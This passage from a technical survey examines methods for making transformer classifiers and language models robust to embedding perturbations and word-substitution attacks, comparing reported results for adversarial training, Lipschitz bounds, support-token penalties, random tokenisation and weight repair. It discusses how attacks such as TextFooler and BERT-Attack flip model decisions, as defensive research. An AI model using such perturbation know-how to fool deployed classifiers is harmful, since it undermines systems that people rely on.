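Attacks and proofs bracket the leakage as they bracket the distance to a flip, except that here the attack gives the lower limit and the proof the upper one. For NOIR the bracket is very wide. If all tokens are equally likely beforehand, the guarantee limits the chance of identifying a token from its randomized embedding to

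$$\frac{e^\varepsilon}{e^\varepsilon + |V| - 1}.$$

With a budget of 13 and a vocabulary of 151,000, the guarantee limits an attacker's chance of recovering each token only to 75%, and with a budget of 27 the limit is practically 100%. Nguyen and colleagues nevertheless put the chance of recovering the gist of a 200-token prompt below $5.5 \times 10^{-11}$ at a budget of 13. They count only one particular set of correctly guessed tokens, although other sets would also reveal the gist. At 75% per token, an attacker would recover about 149 of the 200 on average. The true leakage is probably far lower, since the budget adds up the worst case over 4,096 nearly random entries, but this is supported by the noise formula and the failed attacks rather than by the guarantee.

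## Training for larger stability regions, and what it costs

Disguising an input relies on stability that the model already has. Developers can also train a model to be more stable, but the available methods stabilize different things:

| Method | What it aims to enlarge | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on embeddings | Distance to the nearest flip around training texts | No guarantee |
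| Lipschitz limits on every layer | Certified radius for all inputs | Large accuracy loss under tight limits |
| Support-token penalty | Distance to a singular attention map | No direct link to the decision |
| Varied tokenisations | Tolerance of different splits of the same text | Doesn't cover changes to the text |
| Weight repair | Margins on a chosen set of texts | Certificate covers only the last layers |

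### Training on the worst nearby embedding

Ordinary training lowers the loss on each text as written. Adversarial training on embeddings lowers the highest loss within a budget $r$ around the text:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le r} \mathcal L(\theta;\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

Each training step first runs an inner search, taking a few projected gradient steps to find a harmful $\delta$. The outer update then changes the weights $\theta$ to lower the loss at that $\delta$, keeping the original label $y$ as the target. With ten search steps, training takes roughly eleven times as much compute as usual.

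Suppose a two-class model has a margin of 2, a gradient norm of 8 and a perturbation budget of 0.1. If the margin falls linearly with perturbation size, the worst perturbation lowers it to 1.2 and raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.26. Training can reduce this worst-case loss by shrinking the gradient, which moves the decision boundary farther away. Doubling all the logits also reduces it, to 0.09, but the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction still has size 0.25. A low adversarial loss therefore doesn't prove that the stability region has grown.

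Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *ART*, compare many defences for a BERT classifier of film reviews. These are some of the accuracies on ordinary reviews and under two word-substitution attacks:

| Training | Ordinary reviews | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| PGD-K | 93.2% | 26.0% | 21.0% |
| FreeLB | 93.0% | 29.0% | 21.7% |
| FreeLB++ | 93.2% | 45.3% | 40.6% |
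| ASCC | 87.8% | 19.4% | 11.0% |
| ART | 91.9% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

PGD-K, FreeLB and FreeLB++ are forms of adversarial training on embeddings, and all three slightly raised ordinary accuracy. FreeLB++ uses larger perturbations and more search steps than FreeLB, which probably explains its better results under attack. ASCC, which trains for consistent predictions across synonyms, lost 4.3 points of ordinary accuracy and was still less robust than all three.

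ART, the method of Bouri and colleagues, computes an upper bound on how fast each attention output can change with each input entry, and adds the sum of these bounds to the loss. It needs no inner search for adversarial examples, and on text it trains more than ten times faster than adversarial training. However, the penalty doesn't limit the feed-forward layers or the final classifier, so it can't certify a decision by itself. The accuracies under attack are upper limits, since a better search might change the predicted label of more reviews.

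### Limiting how far each layer can stretch a change

Ordinary attention has no global Lipschitz constant, so guaranteeing one for a transformer requires changing the architecture as well as limiting the weights. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained language models this way with up to 145 million parameters.

The largest factor by which a matrix stretches a vector is its largest singular value. After every training step, they push this value back below a limit. One method, spectral normalization, scales down the whole matrix. Another, the spectral soft cap, applies two polynomials to each singular value $\sigma$ in turn:

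$$p_1(\sigma) = \sigma - \alpha\sigma^3, \qquad p_2(\sigma) = \sigma + \alpha\sigma^3.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the cap shrinks a singular value of 1 by 2.7% but a value of 0.1 by only 0.0003%. Small values, which aren't close to exceeding the limit, stay almost unchanged. The cap works with the Muon optimizer, whose updates have a known maximum size, so $\alpha$ can be just large enough to cancel the growth an update could cause.

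They also changed the residual connections. If a block has a constant of 5, adding its output to its input gives a constant of up to 6, and twelve such layers give up to $6^{12}$, or about two billion. They instead took a weighted average of the input and output, with weight $1/N$ on the block's output in a model of $N$ layers. The same twelve blocks then give at most $(1 + 4/12)^{12} \approx 32$. They also removed layer normalization and divided the attention scores by $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$.

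These are the shares of next tokens that the models predicted correctly on internet text:

| Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| $10^{105}$ | 0.7 billion | 34.8% |
| $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| $10^{134}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.2% |
| $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| None (standard model) | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

Matching the standard model took four times as much training text and a bound too large to certify anything, because weight norms can be as high as 16 and multiply across the layers. There are no results for bounds between 10 and $10^{105}$, so it is unknown how much accuracy a model would lose with a moderately useful bound.

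Even the bound of 10 guarantees little about individual logits, because it measures changes by the root mean square of a vector's entries. With about 50,000 logits, a root-mean-square change of 1 can raise one logit and lower another by 158 each. A margin of 5 therefore guarantees that the decision stays the same only if the embeddings move by at most about 0.0016, in a model whose embeddings have a root mean square of at most 1.

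The true sensitivity of these models may be far below their bounds. On one large batch of text, the largest internal value was 160 in the model with a bound of $10^{264}$ and 148,480 in the standard one. Newhouse and colleagues also tested attacks on small image classifiers. Two of these were about 45% accurate without an attack but had Lipschitz bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8. The one with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy as the attacks grew stronger.

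A smaller transformer trained on Shakespeare did better, reaching 60% accuracy with a tight bound of less than 2. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline. The baseline used a different optimizer and may have been poorly tuned, so the lower loss doesn't show that the bound helped.

### Can a constrained transformer represent enough?

Constrained architectures may lose accuracy because they can't express the functions the task requires. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, prove that at least one such architecture can approximate any function that obeys similar limits.

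Each of its layers takes a small downhill step on a convex function. The feed-forward and attention steps are

$$x - \tau W^\top \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b), \qquad x - \eta \sum_j a_j A y_j,$$

where the $y_j$ are the context tokens and the $a_j$ are softmax weights computed from the scores $x \cdot A y_j$. ReLU replaces negative entries with zero. If $\tau \le 2/\|W\|^2$ and $\eta \le 2/\max_j\|A y_j\|^2$, neither step can move two values of $x$ further apart. In one dimension with $W = 1$ and $b = 0$, the feed-forward step has slope 1 for negative $x$ and $1-\tau$ for positive $x$. For $\tau$ between 0 and 2, both slopes lie between −1 and 1.

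The constant of 1 applies only to the token being processed, with the context held fixed. Changes to the context have a different finite constant, $C$, which depends on the range of the embeddings and the number of layers. The theorem measures context changes by the average distance the tokens move, so moving one of $n$ tokens by $d$ shifts the output by at most $Cd/n$. This resembles attention dilution, but a large $C$ can cancel the benefit of dividing by $n$.

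The result shows that the architecture can represent target functions that are smooth enough, but not that training will find them. A tight limit can still be too restrictive when changing one word should completely change the prediction.

### What support-token training measures

*Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs* (Agarwal, Mavani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a penalty based on another kind of margin. It treats each embedding $x_t$ as an attention-weighted average $\mu_t$ of the earlier embeddings plus noise equal to $x_t - \mu_t$. The average also depends on $x_t$, because the query that sets the weights is computed from $x_t$.

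If embeddings are single numbers, the noise changes with $x_t$ at the rate

$$m_t = 1 - a\,\mathrm{Var}_t,$$

where $a$ is the product of the query and key weights and $\mathrm{Var}_t$ is the attention-weighted variance of the earlier values. Suppose those values are 0 and 2, with equal weights, so that the variance is 1. With $a = 0.25$, the margin is 0.75. With $a = 1$, it is zero, because a small movement of $x_t$ moves the average by the same amount and leaves the noise unchanged. The map from embeddings to noise is then singular, meaning that it can't be reversed locally. The support tokens of a text are the positions closest to this point.

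For vectors, the variance becomes a covariance matrix $\Sigma_t$ and $a$ becomes a matrix $A$. The training loss is

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{CE}} - \lambda \sum_t \log\big|\det(I - \Sigma_t A)\big|,$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual loss for next-token prediction. The penalty grows without limit as a determinant approaches zero.

This margin does not involve logits or a competing answer, so a text can be far from the singular point even when its top two tokens are exactly tied. The matrix $A$ belongs to a separate attention layer added for the penalty, not to the heads that make the prediction. The penalty therefore seems to affect the language model only through the token embeddings that the model shares with this layer.

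Agarwal and colleagues trained two models of about 27.5 million parameters on each of two text collections, one with the penalty and one without. One test adds independent random noise to every token's embedding. The other, called drift, moves all the embeddings along one shared random direction by different random amounts. The results are ratios of perplexity after the perturbation to perplexity before it:

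| Test | Wikipedia: standard / penalty | Books: standard / penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, $\sigma = 0.05$ | 51 / 56 | 33 / 33 |
| Noise, $\sigma = 0.10$ | 311 / 117 | 212 / 76 |
| Noise, $\sigma = 0.25$ | 776 / 365 | 413 / 131 |
| Drift, $\sigma = 1.5$ | 59 / 51 | 41 / 23 |
| Drift, $\sigma = 6.0$ | 419 / 273 | 251 / 108 |

The penalty barely changed perplexity on clean text, from 15.53 to 15.57 on Wikipedia and from 10.73 to 10.71 on books. But its largest gains came at noise levels where the predictions were already useless. At $\sigma = 0.25$ on Wikipedia, perplexity was about 12,200 without the penalty and 5,700 with it, while uniform guessing over the 8,192-entry vocabulary gives 8,192. The penalty gave no improvement at the smallest noise level, where the predictions still had some use.

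The tests use the same absolute noise for both models. The penalty can favor more widely spread embeddings, because these can make the determinants larger, and the same noise would then be smaller relative to the embeddings. A uniform increase in scale can't explain all the results, since it would have helped at $\sigma = 0.05$ too, but a fair comparison should scale the noise to each model's embeddings.

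In the trained models, the barrier pressure falls on only about three to five positions per text, which Agarwal and colleagues interpret as learned support tokens. But these tokens may just be the beginning of each text. The first two positions have at most one earlier token, so their covariance is zero and their determinant is always 1, while training may push the other determinants above 1. Listing the positions of the support tokens would show whether this is the case.

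These experiments show that the penalty can reduce the damage from fairly strong random noise. They don't include a count of changed decisions or a search for harmful directions, so they give no evidence that the penalty increases the size of the smallest perturbation that can change a decision.

### Training on different splits of the same text

A tokenizer normally splits a word in one fixed way, although its vocabulary often allows other splits. "Revolution" might be a single token, or "re", "v", "ol" and "ution". Training on randomly chosen splits teaches the model to treat these sequences alike.

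*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* tests this mainly on word puzzles, such as counting letters. Using random splits only in pre-training gave a 50-million-parameter model mild protection. Fine-tuning with random splits worked much better. After it, a Llama model with about a billion parameters, pre-trained in the usual way, kept almost constant accuracy however finely the test words were split, with no loss on ordinary splits.

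Even randomly split examples in the prompt helped somewhat. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was given ten solved puzzles before each question. Switching the question from ordinary to random splits lowered its accuracy from 83.8% to 72.3% when the examples had ordinary splits, and from 87.0% to 80.2% when they had random splits. The higher starting accuracy with randomly split examples may be specific to these puzzles, since shorter tokens reveal more about a word's letters. On general question sets the benefits were smaller, and accuracy with ordinary splits sometimes dropped by a point or two.

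Worst-case robustness depends on how training samples the splits. The original sampling method favours some splits and can never produce others. Models trained with it tolerated random splits well, but on splits found by searching for the worst case they did noticeably worse than models trained on uniformly sampled splits.

### Repairing known failures

A developer can try to correct a classifier's known failures without retraining the whole model. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changes one weight matrix just before the final classifier. The goal is to find the smallest change that gives every misclassified text a margin of at least 1 and keeps a margin of at least 0.3 on a second set of texts that the model already gets right.

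The margins depend nonlinearly on the weights, so WARP replaces them with a linear approximation. This leaves a quadratic program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. WARP applies the solution, recomputes the approximation and repeats until the actual margins on the repaired texts are large enough. In the experiments this took four to six rounds and corrected every text in the repair sets.

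The wider effects were mixed. Each cell shows accuracy before and after the repair:

| Model and task | General texts | New attacked texts |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, sentiment | 98.2% → 91.4% | 22.3% → 69.0% |
| BERT, sentiment | 98.5% → 92.7% | 23.2% → 64.7% |
| DistilBERT, entailment | 99.2% → 83.8% | 37.4% → 44.1% |
| BERT, entailment | 99.0% → 86.2% | 39.3% → 47.9% |

The entailment task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. With two possible answers, a coin toss would be right half the time, and the repaired models still do worse than that on new attacked texts. The general sets contain only texts that the models classified correctly just before the repair, after a short preparatory fine-tuning, so these sets can reveal new errors but not new successes.

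For a repaired text with margin $g$, the certificate guarantees the decision within a radius of

$$\frac{g}{2\,\|W\|\,\|W_c\|},$$

where $W$ is the repaired matrix, $W_c$ is the final classifier, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the largest stretching factor. This radius limits the movement of the vector entering the repaired layer. Turning it into a guarantee for tokens would require a bound for all the layers before that. On sentiment, the average radius was 0.222 for DistilBERT but only 0.020 for BERT, whose repaired matrix stretches vectors far more.

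In random tests, labels first flipped at about 25 times the certified radius for DistilBERT and 250 to 400 times for BERT. Hsu and colleagues conclude that the true robustness is much greater than the guarantee, but the DistilBERT result doesn't show this for worst-case changes. The vector has 768 entries, so a random step typically has to be about 28 times as long as the shortest one to cross a flat boundary. A factor of 25 could therefore arise even if the certificate were exact. A gradient search in the same space would be a much better test of worst-case robustness.

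### When subtracting noise makes attention more sensitive

Making attention more selective can also make it easier to attack. Differential attention computes two attention maps, $A_1$ and $A_2$, and uses $A_1 - \lambda A_2$ to cancel attention both give to irrelevant content. Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, studied how this subtraction affects sensitivity to worst-case input changes.

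Let $\rho$ be the size of the second map's gradient relative to the first, and $\theta$ the angle between the two gradients. Compared with $A_1$ alone, subtraction multiplies the sensitivity by

$$\sqrt{1 + \lambda^2\rho^2 - 2\lambda\rho\cos\theta}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.8$ and $\rho = 1$, the factor is 0.2 if the gradients point the same way, 1.28 if they are at right angles, and 1.8 if they point in opposite directions. Subtraction therefore cancels most of a disturbance that moves both maps the same way, but an attacker can look for one that moves them in opposite directions.

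The experiments used image models. In a one-layer model on CIFAR-10, raising the starting value of $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.8 increased ordinary accuracy from 86.1% to 87.0%. It also increased the success rate of attacks that change each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range, from 41% to 85%. At 0.95, the attack success rate was 42%, so more subtraction doesn't always make the model more fragile.

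Adding layers of differential attention also made models harder to fool with these very small attacks. With enough layers, they became more robust than models with standard attention. When each pixel could change by four levels, attacks on both kinds of model usually succeeded.

Takahashi and colleagues explain the crossover with a noise-cancellation factor $\alpha$ in each layer. They compare $(\alpha L_{\text{diff}})^D$ with $L_{\text{std}}^D$, where $D$ is the number of layers and $L_{\text{diff}}$ and $L_{\text{std}}$ are the layers' Lipschitz constants, and conclude that the larger expression becomes the smaller one at some depth. But if $\alpha$ and the constants stay the same, whichever expression is smaller at one layer is smaller at every depth. The crossover was observed in experiments but still needs an explanation. Language models may behave differently.

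### Do robustness and accuracy have to conflict?

Large stability regions conflict with accuracy when texts with different right answers lie too close together. Stability regions for different answers can't overlap, so if the embeddings of two such texts are 0.5 apart, the radii of their regions can add up to at most 0.5. If all texts with different right answers are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier can classify them all correctly with a radius of $r$ around each.

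A Lipschitz limit also restricts a model's confidence. Suppose there are two classes, the texts are again 0.5 apart, and the lead of one class over the other can change by at most 2 per unit of distance. The two margins then add up to at most 1. A model that splits this equally can classify both texts correctly, but it can assign each correct class a probability of only 62%. This would raise its loss without lowering its accuracy.

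Training for robustness reduced accuracy in some experiments but not in others. The language model with a Lipschitz bound of 10 had about half the accuracy of the standard one. With WARP, larger repair sets improved results on new attacked texts but lowered general accuracy by 5 to 10 points. Adversarial training on embeddings slightly improved the film-review classifier, and training on varied splits preserved ordinary accuracy. The two image classifiers with equal accuracy are weaker evidence that robustness can be gained without losing accuracy, because their 45% is far below what other models achieve on the same images.

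Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FragileFlow*, add evidence against a necessary conflict. They penalize probability that goes to wrong options on multiple-choice questions, mainly where the right option has a small or negative lead. If the lead is $\Delta$ and the safety buffer is $\gamma$, the weight of an example is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\gamma-\Delta)/\kappa}},$$

where $\kappa$ controls how sharp the cut-off is. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 0.1$, a correct answer with a lead of 0.1 has a weight of 0.98, while one with a lead of 1.5 has almost none. Unlike the support-token penalty, this one targets the decision margin directly. Li and colleagues report that it preserved ordinary accuracy and, in most settings, improved accuracy under perturbation for the worst-performing class.

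The text perturbations are typos, distracting additions and changes of format, none of which should change the answer. A model can pass such tests because its answers depend too little on the question. In the extreme case, a classifier that labels every review positive has an unlimited stability radius.

Adversarial training can encourage this failure if its perturbation budget is too large. Training uses the same target label for every input in the ball around an example, so a ball around "ashamed" that also contains "proud" trains the model to give both the same label. Detecting this requires pairs of texts in which a small edit changes the right answer, and a pair should count as correct only if both answers are right. A model that gives both texts the same answer can still get half the individual answers right, but it gets no pairs right.

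### Checking a model before and after training

An assessor should run the same five checks on the original and the retrained model:

1. **Clean accuracy.** Use new texts that include some the original model got wrong, and count changes in both directions.
2. **Margin.** Record the median and the low end, but don't count a larger margin as an improvement unless the distance to a flip grows too.
3. **Certified radius.** Use the same proof method, norm and starting layer for both models.
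4. **Attack radius.** Run a fresh search against each model, because changes that fooled the old one may just miss the new one's weak points.
5. **Sensitivity to meaningful edits.** Measure the share of pairs in which the model answers both versions correctly.

Here are made-up results for one original model and two retrained versions:

| Check | Original | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
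| Clean accuracy | 92% | 92% | 91% |
| Median margin | 3.0 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Median certified radius | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Median attack radius | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Meaningful pairs correct | 84% | 84% | 57% |

Version A has logits twice as large as the original's but is no more robust. Version B tolerates larger embedding changes and loses only one point of clean accuracy, but it keeps the same answer after many edits that should change it. If those edits matter for the intended use, the original is the better choice.
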